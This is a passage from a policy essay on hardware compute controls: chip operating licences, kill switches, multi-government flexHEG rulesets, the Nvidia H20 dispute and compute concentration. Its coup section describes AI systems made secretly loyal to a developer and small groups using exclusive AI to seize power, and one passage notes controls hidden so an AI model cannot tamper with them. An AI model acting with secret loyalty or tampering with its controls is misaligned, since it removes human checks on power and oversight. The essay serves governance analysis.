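Companies have sold chips with weaker controls of this kind. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards in 2021. Intel sold licences that switched on extra functions in its Xeon server processors. Critics complained that customers were paying twice for circuits they already owned, Tom's Hardware reported. Intel archived the project's code in November 2025, according to TechSpot. Intel's product shows that a processor can check a licence when the buyer cooperates, but it locked only extra functions. An AI developer would have much more reason to object to a lock on the whole chip and to try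 to break it.

### How long a licence should last

A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, can perform about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). If the issuer grants a licence for that many FLOP and then refuses the next one, the customer can still run the chip for 30 days at full speed, or for 75 days at 40% of full speed. An equivalent licence measured in clock cycles would expire after about 30 days of running time however hard the chip worked, so the issuer could better predict when a refusal would take effect.

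The table shows how much computing a developer with 10,000 such chips could do after receiving its last licences. The final column compares this with a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Length at full load | FLOP per chip | FLOP for 10,000 chips | Share of a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^19 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 9% |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10^20 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 60% |
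| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 260% |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10^21 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 780% |

With new 30-day licences, the developer could train two models of that size after the issuer decided to stop it. With one-day licences, it could complete less than a tenth of the training for one.

A one-day licence would stop a developer that has done nothing wrong just as quickly. Renting 10,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $480,000 a day, whether or not they run. A developer facing that bill and a delay to its next model might accept conditions that it would have challenged in court if its licence had a month left. Microsoft restored Nayara Energy's services within eight days of suspending them, so a customer with most of a 30-day licence left could have kept running its chips throughout a dispute of that length. The appeals court took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case against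 the Pentagon, and no licence short enough to stop a dangerous training run would last that long.

Short licences also make accidental shutdowns more likely. If one in every 100,000 renewals failed by mistake, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose a chip about every ten days with daily licences, and about every ten months with 30-day licences. Losing one chip can interrupt a training run that uses all of them. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests making licences last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection to the issuer.

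Owners could protect themselves by saving up licences. Three unused 30-day licences would keep a chip running for three months after a refusal. Petrie's 2024 paper treats this as an attack on the system, and suggests that regulators demand proof that owners have used their old licences before granting more. A refusal would then stop the chip sooner, but owners would lose their main defence against an unfair issuer.

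I expect long licences to be enough for data centres in countries with cooperative governments, because officials there can order the operator to stop a dangerous run within hours, even if the licence is still valid.

 

Short licences add most where the law can't reach, such as for smuggled chips.

### What a sole issuer could do

An issuer acting alone could refuse to renew one customer's licence while renewing everyone else's. As with customer checks at cloud companies, a long delay would have the same effect as a refusal and would be hard to prove deliberate.

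The issuer could also attach conditions that have nothing to do with safety. When the US government asked for 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue, it was bargaining over chips that Nvidia hadn't yet shipped. With operating licences, it could renegotiate every month over chips that customers already owned. Some conditions would be reasonable. For example, CNAS would let the issuer withhold renewal from owners who refused a legally required check. But the chip checks only the licence's signature, so the issuer could enforce unreasonable conditions in the same way.

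Renewals would give the issuer information too. Petrie's 2024 design lets the issuer ask for the owner's name, the chip's location and its purpose. Even without those details, an issuer that measured licences in FLOP could see how heavily a customer was using its chips. A developer that used up 10,000 monthly licences in 30 days would be running its chips at full capacity, perhaps to finish a large model.

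A government that issued licences could give its own chips enormous allowances, or buy chips without the licence check. O'Gara and colleagues think hardware controls would presumably have to cover government and military chips too, but they expect governments to guard information about those chips closely. Other countries would then have little way to know whether the issuing government was following its own rules.

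If the chipmaker issued the licences, its home government could pressure or order it to refuse a customer. Petrie would keep chipmakers out of the decision because they might approve too many requests for fear of bad publicity if they refused. Chipmakers could also use licences for commercial ends. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies could enforce their terms of service this way, for instance against customers who train AI on cheaper gaming chips. An independent regulator would have no commercial motive, but it would still answer to one country's laws.

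### How much power this adds

O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of an August 2024 workshop, warn that an agency monitoring AI chips could learn a lot about companies and the public, and might control which AI work went ahead. Even an honest agency would attract attackers who wanted to steal its information or disrupt other people's work. Leaks could also speed up a race between developers, as each learned of the others' breakthroughs or feared losing its own.

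They nevertheless doubt that the added danger is large. Authoritarian governments already use facial recognition and internet censorship, and the report calls the marginal effect of chip controls "unclear" by comparison. This argument is good for surveillance of ordinary people, most of whom will never own a data-centre chip, but much weaker for the power to stop chips, because facial recognition can't shut down a foreign company's data centre. A government can already order an operator within its borders to shut down or have the electricity cut off, so an operating licence would mainly add power over chips abroad.

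The report's safeguards include covering only the highest-risk chips, publishing how the mechanism works and reviewing the rules at least once a year. It also suggests chips could enforce agreed rules themselves instead of reporting to a regulator. That would protect trade secrets, but the chips' owner would depend on whoever could change the rules.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, about two weeks after the US government let the company resume H20 sales. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The state-run People's Daily then demanded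 "convincing security proofs", and another state outlet, Yuyuan Tantian, said that a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown" (The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*).

The regulator may have been sincere, since American researchers had published designs for such switches. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation was convenient. Nvidia couldn't easily disprove it, because a hidden switch is very hard to rule out in a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

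Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded in early August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should never have them, because a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He pointed to the failure of the Clipper chip, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He did not object to features like "find my phone", which are optional and controlled by the user.

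Supporters of chip controls reply that a narrow function the maker discloses and the owner can inspect is very different from a hidden switch. In a January 2024 report, CNAS said operating licences needed no secret monitoring or backdoors. In December 2024 it gave the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that lets iPhones and MacBooks run only legitimate operating systems and so helps deter theft.

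That reply addresses secrecy but not dependence. A buyer who knows about the dealer's remote control still can't drive if the dealer applies the brake. But disclosure lets buyers negotiate, choose another supplier or prepare for a refusal, as long as they have alternatives. Reber's post also overstates how much a narrow control would affect. It lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the uses of Nvidia's chips, whereas CNAS and O'Gara and colleagues mainly want to cover chips in large AI data centres.

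Nvidia has since made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. It will also send inspectors to check sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). This is consistent with Reber's promise about kill switches, because the tool reports where chips are but doesn't stop them from running.

### Reporting a chip or stopping it

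A chip with an operating licence stops on its own if it fails a check, so a mistake in the system causes an outage, and the owner has to persuade somebody to turn the chip back on. A chip that only reports its location keeps running after a failed check, and a mistake leads to an inquiry instead. Officials who want to stop that chip must persuade a court, the data centre's operator or a foreign government to act, and any of these can refuse.

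Reporting is therefore safer for owners, but it does little about a chip already smuggled to a country whose government won't help. Licensing could make that chip useless. It could also expose less about users, since an issuer needs only the chip's ID to renew a licence, but it gives the issuer more power over them.

A small change can turn a system that reports a chip's location into one that can shut the chip down. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to function. The location check would be the same as in a reporting system, but a slow connection could shut down an honest owner's chips. CNAS noted that governments could require the necessary features in chips without using them immediately. That would help in an emergency, but it would also leave a dormant switch that a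 later government or an intruder could use, like the unused wiretapping function in Vodafone's network.

If a country wants only to find smuggled chips, it should buy chips that can report their location but have no firmware command for halting or slowing work. Outside experts should be able to confirm after every update that no such command exists. A law forbidding officials to use the command would be easier to reverse than leaving it out of the firmware.

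### Making refusal less damaging

A chip could slow down when its licence expires instead of halting. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) tested such slowdowns on a simulated Nvidia A100. They wanted a less disruptive way to restrain a misbehaving AI model than a full shutdown. Cutting a single memory resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. Some cuts mainly slowed the stage in which a model processes a prompt, and others the stage in which it generates an answer.

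Slowing a chip instead of stopping it could keep a hospital's AI service running while its provider disputed a refusal to renew the licence. But officials who would hesitate to shut down a company might be willing to slow its chips by a fifth. Ma and colleagues' controls are also hidden from software so that an AI model can't tamper with them. A licensing system should at least show the owner the current limit, the remaining allowance and the reason for any reduction, even if the owner can't change them.

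A reserve of licences that the issuer couldn't withhold would be another protection. Under Petrie's 2024 design, the issuer could sign several months of licences in advance and deposit them with a court, which would release them if it found a refusal unjustified. The 2025 design would not allow advance signing, because the issuer must sign a new random number that each block creates for every request. The court would therefore need its own signing key, which a thief could also steal. Using different keys for different batches of chips, as Petrie suggests, would limit the damage from a theft.

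Designers also need to plan for the possibility that the issuer disappears. A chip could stop requiring licences after, say, six years, when newer chips would have made it less useful for training the most advanced models. Large numbers of old chips could still be dangerous, so a regulator might want a longer period. But without an end date, an owner's chips would work only as long as the issuer was willing and able to renew their licences.

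## Chip rules that several parties must sign

An operating licence lets one issuer stop another party's chips. A chip could instead accept new rules only after several governments, including rivals, have signed them, so that none could change the rules alone. The most detailed design of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Nobody has publicly built a complete one.

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, came up with the idea of a chip that would enforce internationally agreed rules without reporting to anyone, so that no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed the proposal. Two of its four authors, including Dalrymple, worked at ARIA that year. A three-part study for ARIA followed in April 2025.

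By 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues had given up some of the original idea. In their overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), they accept that a chip can't recognise malicious intent and that inspectors would have to examine early versions for tampering. Inspectors need to know where the chips are, so the scheme would need a chip registry after all.

### The second processor and its enclosure

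In a flexHEG device, a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt them, and sign attestations about what the chip has done. For example, it could prove, without revealing the exact figure, that a developer trained a model with less than 10^26 FLOP.

When thousands of chips share a computation, they must avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip added the total it received to its own, the first chip would now report 5,000 FLOP instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, solve this by having each chip keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data. For a million chips, the list would take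 about 30 megabytes. A developer could still disguise the results of an earlier training run as ordinary training data, so auditors would have to check large inputs or the processor would have to delay them.

The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor would share a sealed enclosure with sensors. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip, for instance with a voltage surge. A seal that shows tampering is enough if the device only has to prove what a chip has done, because inspectors can follow up later. But a device that enforces rules has to disable the chip before an attacker can get around them. The self-destruct circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

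Some of this exists in other forms. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell cryptographic modules with the highest US government rating for physical protection, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. But AI chips would be harder to protect because they give off much more heat and the attackers would include governments. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) described tests of a self-destruct mechanism for AI chips. The mechanism was built from commercially available products.

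The design would be open to everyone. Engineers from rival countries would have to justify each choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a backdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. A factory could still add one, so testers would examine a random sample of finished devices. Examining one in every thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000. Random testing is much weaker against a spy who wants to steal a model, because a single compromised device might be enough.

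### Proving compliance or enforcing it

Governments could use flexHEG chips in two kinds of agreement. In a verification agreement, each government would use the chips to prove that its data centres were following agreed norms, and the others would retaliate if it broke the norms or stopped providing proof. In a ruleset agreement, the chips themselves would block forbidden work, such as a very large training run without the required safety tests.

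Verification gives a controller information about chips but no way to turn them off. Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that verification would let countries export chips widely, whereas tight restrictions on access can "entrench power asymmetries". Aarne and Petrie add that the owner would always know what the chip was proving and could refuse. But a government could punish an owner in its territory for refusing, so this protects owners from secret surveillance more than from legal pressure.

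Chip rules that several parties must sign would also apply to smuggled chips, and a government that no longer wanted the agreement couldn't simply ignore them. If the rules worked well enough, most chips might not need tracking. But whoever could change the rules could restrict every chip with almost no effort. The rules would also have to be technical, because a chip used to search for software flaws can't detect whether its owner will repair them or exploit them.

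A compromise between the two is what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. An owner would lock its own chips into a ruleset for a fixed period and prove to others that it couldn't undo the lock. Two governments could exchange such commitments, and renew them well before they ran out, without either needing a key to the other's chips.

### Five signatures out of seven

Suppose seven governments each hold a signing key, and chips accept a new ruleset signed by any five of them. The guarantee processor checks each signature against a stored list of public keys, ignores duplicates and unknown signers, and installs the ruleset once it counts five valid signatures. Any five governments can therefore impose a rule, and any three can block one by refusing to sign, because only four would be left.

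This assumes that the seven are independent. If several keys belong to agencies or companies that answer to one government, that government needs much less help:

| Keys that answer to one government | Other signers it needs to impose a rule | Other signers it needs to block a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | None |
| 4 | 1 | None |
| 5 | None | None |

Aarne and Petrie mainly consider a stricter system, in which a small group of major states or blocs must all sign each rule. Each approver could then veto any rule aimed at it. But the government least worried about a danger could also block a rule to address it, and each additional approver would make agreement slower. Smaller states could share one key as a bloc, which would give them a reason to join.

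Requiring signatures from a supermajority, such as five parties out of seven, is faster than requiring them from everyone, but it lets the majority use the rules against the minority. Five governments could agree on a rule that slowed only the type of chip used in a sixth country, perhaps to make it share its technology. A major power would probably refuse to join unless it had a veto. However, a supermajority could restrain a government that had become too powerful, while a veto would let that government block the attempt.

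Signers also need to agree on how to change the list of signers. In *flexHEG*, a talk about the design, Dalrymple (2025) said there should be "a quorum to change the quorum". A scheme run by one or a few countries could then admit others without replacing any chips. But signers could also use this power to shrink the group. If five of seven signatures were enough to change the list, five governments could expel the other two and set a new threshold of three out of five. Any three of them could then make rules for everyone. Changing the list or the threshold should therefore take more signatures than an ordinary rule, and perhaps all seven.

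### When a ruleset expires

Owners would have little reason to install a stricter ruleset if the old one worked forever. Aarne and Petrie would have each ruleset expire after perhaps three months, or after one month at first so that engineers could fix faults quickly. When a ruleset expired, the chip would lock until its owner installed a new version.

Expiry lets governments that can block a new rule also shut down the chips. If talks about the next ruleset broke down, three of the seven governments could lock every chip within three months by withholding their signatures. They could demand almost anything in return for signing. A government that had secretly found a way around the restrictions would gain the most, since its own chips would keep running.

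To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the signers extend the current ruleset without changing it. It is hard to decide how many. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly sign a stricter ruleset while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. The table shows the options when a new ruleset needs five signatures out of seven:

| Signatures needed to extend the old ruleset | Refusals needed to lock the chips | Could two opponents of a new ruleset keep the old one going? |
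|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | No |
| 4 | 4 | No |
| 5 | 3 | No |

Requiring three signatures to extend the old ruleset looks like the best choice here. Locking the chips would then take as many governments as imposing a rule, and any three that blocked a new ruleset could keep the old one running. Once five governments had signed a new ruleset, the two opponents could extend the old one only if at least one of the five broke its word. But if one government controlled three keys, it could sign the new ruleset and secretly extend the old one by itself.

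Aarne and Petrie propose two defences against someone secretly signing two conflicting rulesets. Chips could attest which ruleset they were running, although a government might claim to have lost the ones that didn't. The signing keys could also be kept inside guarded processors that numbered each signature, so that nobody could hide a second one. How to build this second defence is still a research question.

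Some people might prefer to keep the kill switch, since advanced AI could affect everyone and there is a case for letting any major government halt its development. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more practical if the veto covered only chips for research and development, while chips that ran finished models kept working. Even then, a government could use the veto to get trade concessions unrelated to AI.

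### A fallback that nobody can withdraw

A fallback ruleset would let a chip keep doing limited work after its main ruleset expired. Aarne and Petrie call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. It could permit any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world, because criminals could probably get that much computing power anyway. It could also permit specific tasks that the signers had irrevocably approved, such as running a model they had found to be safe.

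With such a fallback, the three governments in the example could no longer switch everything off. A hospital running an approved model would keep its service, and a university could continue small experiments. Even five governments couldn't take those uses away. But three could still stop all large training runs by letting the main ruleset expire, so an AI developer would still depend on them. Allowing three signatures to extend the ruleset would help the developer more, and the two protections work well together.

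The fallback has to be permanent to protect anyone, so nobody can force owners to fix its mistakes. If an attacker found a way to join many small clusters into a large one, the same method would work on every chip with that fallback. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous years later. The fallback also has to allow enough to be useful without putting the work that worries the signers beyond their control.

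The signers would also have to control approvals jointly, since a government that could approve its own work could exempt itself from the rules. The biggest drawback is that the best protection against the governments that write the rules, a fallback, might be missing from the first chips to enforce them. Aarne and Petrie say a fallback would be very hard to include in early versions of flexHEG.

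### Limits on future rules

Dalrymple wanted the signers to be able to give up powers permanently. For instance, an update could bar all later rulesets from making chips report to an authority. He also required that the chip never help anybody spy secretly on its owner, whatever updates it receives, and that it work even if data can flow into the data centre but not out. Any rule that stops a computation would have to be public, apart from confidential details such as the contents of a safety test, so that no government has a secret means of control.

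Limits on future rules would be hard to build. Engineers would need a precise language for writing rules, and exact definitions in that language of terms like "reporting to an authority" or "kill switch". They would also need a layer of firmware that nobody could change, to reject any update that broke the limits. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Banning rules that unfairly favour one country would be even harder, because a limit on a certain type of chip might be neutral or might be aimed at the only country that uses it.

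A simpler limit is a ratchet, which would let later rulesets remove restrictions but never add any. The signers could achieve this by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. No later government could then add a reporting duty or a shut-off to a chip already in use.

With a ratchet, however, nobody could tighten the rules in response to a new danger or force owners to fix a security flaw. It therefore works best if the first ruleset is very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments agreeing on such a ruleset after a serious AI incident, banning all large computations and then allowing them type by type. Whoever approved those exceptions would have great influence over which companies and countries could resume work first.

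In their overview, Petrie and colleagues recommend configuring the chips for verification for now, perhaps with binding commitments, and leaving out forced updates. This is probably the safest choice because it gives the signers no power over the chips that they could later misuse.

### Processors made by rival blocs

Two rival blocs may never trust the same guarantee processor. Each could make its own to a common specification, and every device would contain both. The device would act only if both processors gave the same output, so a backdoor in one would achieve little on its own. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs didn't collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting the part that compares the outputs inside several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They think the proposal could remain viable even if this duplication raised the extra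 cost from, say, 5% to 10%.

If a device locks whenever its processors disagree, though, either bloc could stop it by hiding a flaw that made its own processor give a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this risk in their technical study, which also describes a version with three processors from different manufacturers. The device would act on the answer that two of the three gave, so one faulty processor couldn't stop it. But the blocs would have to find a third manufacturer that neither expected to side with the other.

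Each bloc could make the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Exchanging guarantee processors in the same way would be dangerous, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that let it shut down its rival's chips.

### What governments could promise each other

Governments might want more than safety rules. If AI speeds up AI research, a country with a small lead could pull so far ahead that its rivals felt threatened enough to attack first. Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise that might reassure those rivals.

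A **balance-of-power guarantee** would stop any major state from getting too far ahead. The chips could cap the compute used to train a model, or governments could cap the total in their data centres. Better algorithms would gradually weaken such caps. A cap could also lock in today's inequality, and China would hardly agree to freeze current shares, since its companies own so little of the world's AI compute. Instead, much of each bloc's AI compute could require an operating licence from the other. Either bloc could then shut down that compute by withholding the licence, and the weaker one could use this power to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology.

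FlexHEG chips would make sharing models less dangerous, because they could let a country run a foreign model privately on its own hardware without being able to copy or alter it. Neither the foreign developer nor its government could withdraw the model later. With these chips, European customers would have kept an equivalent of Fable 5 in June 2026, but nobody could have recalled the model if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials believed.

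A **sovereignty guarantee** would let one country pull ahead as long as it didn't threaten the others' independence. That country might promise to build only defensive weapons, or not to develop technology that could defeat the others' nuclear deterrents. Such promises would be extremely hard to verify. Inspectors can look for known kinds of missile defence, but they would have to monitor a country's whole research system to rule out an unforeseen weapon. It is also hard to define a defensive drone that couldn't be used to attack.

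The leading country would prefer a sovereignty guarantee because it could keep most of its advantage. A lagging country would have good reason to insist on a balance of power early, since its bargaining position would weaken as the gap grew.

### Whether governments would keep the agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine whether two rival blocs would keep their word. Each bloc values the agreement at 1. Winning an AI race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If one bloc breaks the agreement first, the other follows and a race begins. The race ends in catastrophe with probability c, and otherwise the bloc that broke the agreement first wins with probability p. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth

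W × (1 − c) × p

and a bloc does better by keeping the agreement if this is less than 1.

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie assume that winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. The agreement then holds if the first bloc to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning. They base the risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They double that figure because the survey didn't assume an uncontrolled race and covered only the very worst outcomes.

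The result depends heavily on how much governments want to win. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the 74% falls to 56%, little better than an even chance. In the main example, once the risk of catastrophe exceeds a third, breaking the agreement never pays. (The general threshold is 1 − 1/W. The appendix prints it as 1/W, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

The model's least realistic assumption is that governments would consider losing to a rival as bad as a nuclear war or the loss of control over AI. If losing to a rival were worth half as much as the agreement, the 74% in the main example would fall to 61%. Another assumption is that any breach ends the agreement at once, but real governments would argue about ambiguous cases such as a refused inspection.

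A country that is already ahead may not want to join. Suppose it values winning a race at 1.5 times the agreement, and losing or a catastrophe at zero. If it had an 80% chance of winning a race that avoided catastrophe, it would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Its rival could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification agreements would probably be more stable than rulesets, even though they are easier to leave. If one side cheated on a verification agreement, the other could quickly use its own chips without restriction. Under a ruleset, a country that found a way around the rules could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. It could also refuse to sign any update that would lift those restrictions. But a verification agreement might collapse suddenly, leaving both sides with huge numbers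 of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

The model can't show whether a stable agreement would be fair, because it has only two players and leaves out smaller countries, companies and citizens. Two blocs could keep an agreement for decades because it prevented anyone else from catching up.

### Collusion, emergencies and citizens

Signers that are formally independent can still depend on each other. The US government has already bargained with chip-export licences, and it could get another signature by offering a government licences if it signed and delaying them if it refused. Publishing every signature with written reasons would make such deals easier to notice but wouldn't prevent them. It would be better to choose signers with different interests and suppliers, and to count those that depend on the same patron as one signer.

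Collecting several signatures also takes time. Dalrymple wants chips to be able to receive new rules about every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe. The chips might be able to update that often, but five governments would struggle to review a new ruleset in ten minutes, and a government that signed without reading the rules would not be a safeguard. Also, if chips locked whenever they missed an update, a broken satellite link could stop a data centre within minutes.

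One solution is to require fewer signatures for small changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest this for settings within an agreed range. In the example, three governments could be allowed to lower the limit on training runs for a week, after which the change would lapse unless five agreed to keep it. The same three shouldn't be able to renew it, or they could keep the emergency limit in place indefinitely. FlexHEG wouldn't protect a developer from its own government, which could still order the data centre to stop.

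Requiring several governments to sign chip rules would not protect citizens from rules that suit every government. The signing governments might all like a rule that chips run only models with an officially approved filter, even if their citizens would reject it. Aarne and Petrie would limit the agreement to threats to international security, write protections into national laws or constitutions, and keep enforcement out of personal devices. Those are good limits, but legal protections do little in countries where courts can't overrule the government.

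A country could also divide its own key among several people. *Governable AI* (2025), a separate proposal for rules enforced by hardware, would let a signature require approval from a chosen number of authorised people, such as a parliamentary majority. A country's signature might then need the support of its government, opposition legislators and a judge. Foreigners couldn't easily tell whether these people were free to refuse, and Aarne and Petrie expect states to make their representatives vote together.

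Hardware limits could sometimes protect citizens. Aarne and Petrie point out that if most of a country's military ran on AI, whoever controlled those systems would in effect control the country. Chips that needed signatures from several institutions could make it harder for one leader to use the army against the others.

### Older chips and years of development

A shared ruleset binds only the chips that contain it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building flexHEG into all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when chipmakers start work. Adding flexHEG parts to existing chips would be faster, but the result would be easier to defeat.

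Until then, governments could exempt themselves by keeping older chips in secret data centres. Aarne and Petrie accept that proving no such sites exist would be difficult. If a country became able to make advanced chips alone, which none can do yet, it could also go back to producing chips without these rules, though its rivals would probably have time to notice.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG in large data centres by 2027, a date that now looks out of reach. They estimated that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version. In 2024 the investor Jaan Tallinn and two other funders planned to give $4.1 million to related projects, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). The largest share, about $1.2 million, was for the company Amodo Design. An early prototype that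 measured a chip's power use existed by 2025. There seems to be no public record of a flexHEG grant or a complete prototype from 2026.

Some of the necessary technology has advanced for commercial reasons. Early in 2026 Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat describes as the first system to protect data across a whole rack of 72 AI chips. Ansari had called the lack of such protection for groups of chips a central obstacle to using the technology for AI governance. But Nvidia designed the system's protection to keep customers' data confidential, not to enforce a treaty against the customer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that chipmakers don't plan for physical attacks.

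Other researchers are trying to avoid the need for a trusted processor. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose attaching taps to every cable that carries data in or out of a data centre, to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later demand some of the original data, check it against the fingerprint and have a secure facility test whether the work broke the rules. The paper estimates that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (May 2026) warns that taps have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective.

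Taps would reveal less than a processor that can see inside each chip. They also couldn't stop a forbidden training run, so governments would have to respond to a violation with sanctions or other pressure. But governments could add taps to data centres with existing chips, and nobody would get a key that could turn those chips off.

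## Whether power would be less concentrated without compute controls

If a chip has no shut-off mechanism, nobody can misuse that mechanism, but the chip still belongs to whoever could afford it. The potential for abuse is therefore an argument against a compute control only if power would be less concentrated, or less harmful, without the control.

Without public rules, companies would still decide who gets compute. Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 under its own terms of service, and Nvidia chooses which neoclouds receive its chips. A government that gives up a narrow control may replace it with a broader one. If Congress rejected location checks as too intrusive, the Commerce Department might refuse more export licences for fear of smuggling.

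### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates Google's holdings alone at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, almost five times the holdings of all Chinese companies combined. Owners rent out much of their compute, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates how much the leading developers use.

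| Developer | Compute used in December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

That totals about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world's stock. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, and Epoch AI thinks the leading developers' share could become much larger within a few years.

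Compute controls did not cause most of this concentration, since no US rule limits who can buy AI chips inside the country. They do help explain why China has so little AI compute. Nvidia used to earn 20–25% of its revenue there, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article that argues for keeping the controls. Suppose that without export controls Chinese companies owned 20% of the world's AI compute instead of 5%, and everyone else's share shrank in proportion. The five American companies would still own about 60%.

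Export controls therefore widen the gap between countries much more than the gap between American companies. Some people want a wider gap between countries. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead". Such a lead would still concentrate power, and it would be safe only as long as the leading countries stayed democratic.

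### A coup that needs few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a few people could use advanced AI to take over a country. People trying to seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check. A head of state could replace officials with systems that obey only that leader, or a developer could sell the army systems that are secretly loyal to the developer. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

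Compute matters most for exclusive access, because a group with enough chips could run huge numbers of copies of a model that nobody outside had seen. The group would still need robots, weapons or people to carry out its plans, and a company's employees might notice and object. Competitors are also close behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. But if AI made AI research ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

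Compute controls could either restrain such a group or help it, depending on where the group is:

| Control | Group inside an AI company | Group inside the government that runs the control |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Could reveal a secret project | Show the group what its rivals are building |
| Export licences | Have little effect on it | Keep foreign rivals behind |
| Training licence | Could stop its next model | Could stop rivals' models while exempting its own |
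| Operating licence from one issuer | Could shut off its chips | Could shut off everyone else's chips |
| Chip rules signed by several independent parties | Could limit its chips | Could limit its chips, if the rules cover them |

Most controls would help a group inside the government, especially if the government's data centres were exempt. Balance-of-power guarantees would not prevent this, because they limit one country's lead over others, not a leader's power at home.

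Training reports would also not cover much of what a group in a company could do with the company's compute. A coup would mostly use models that had already finished training. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models for customers. A company could secretly divert some of that compute without starting a training run. To detect this, an outside auditor would need to know how the company divides its compute among customers, research and internal use.

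### Dangers that could justify watching everyone

The best-known argument for accepting much more surveillance is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

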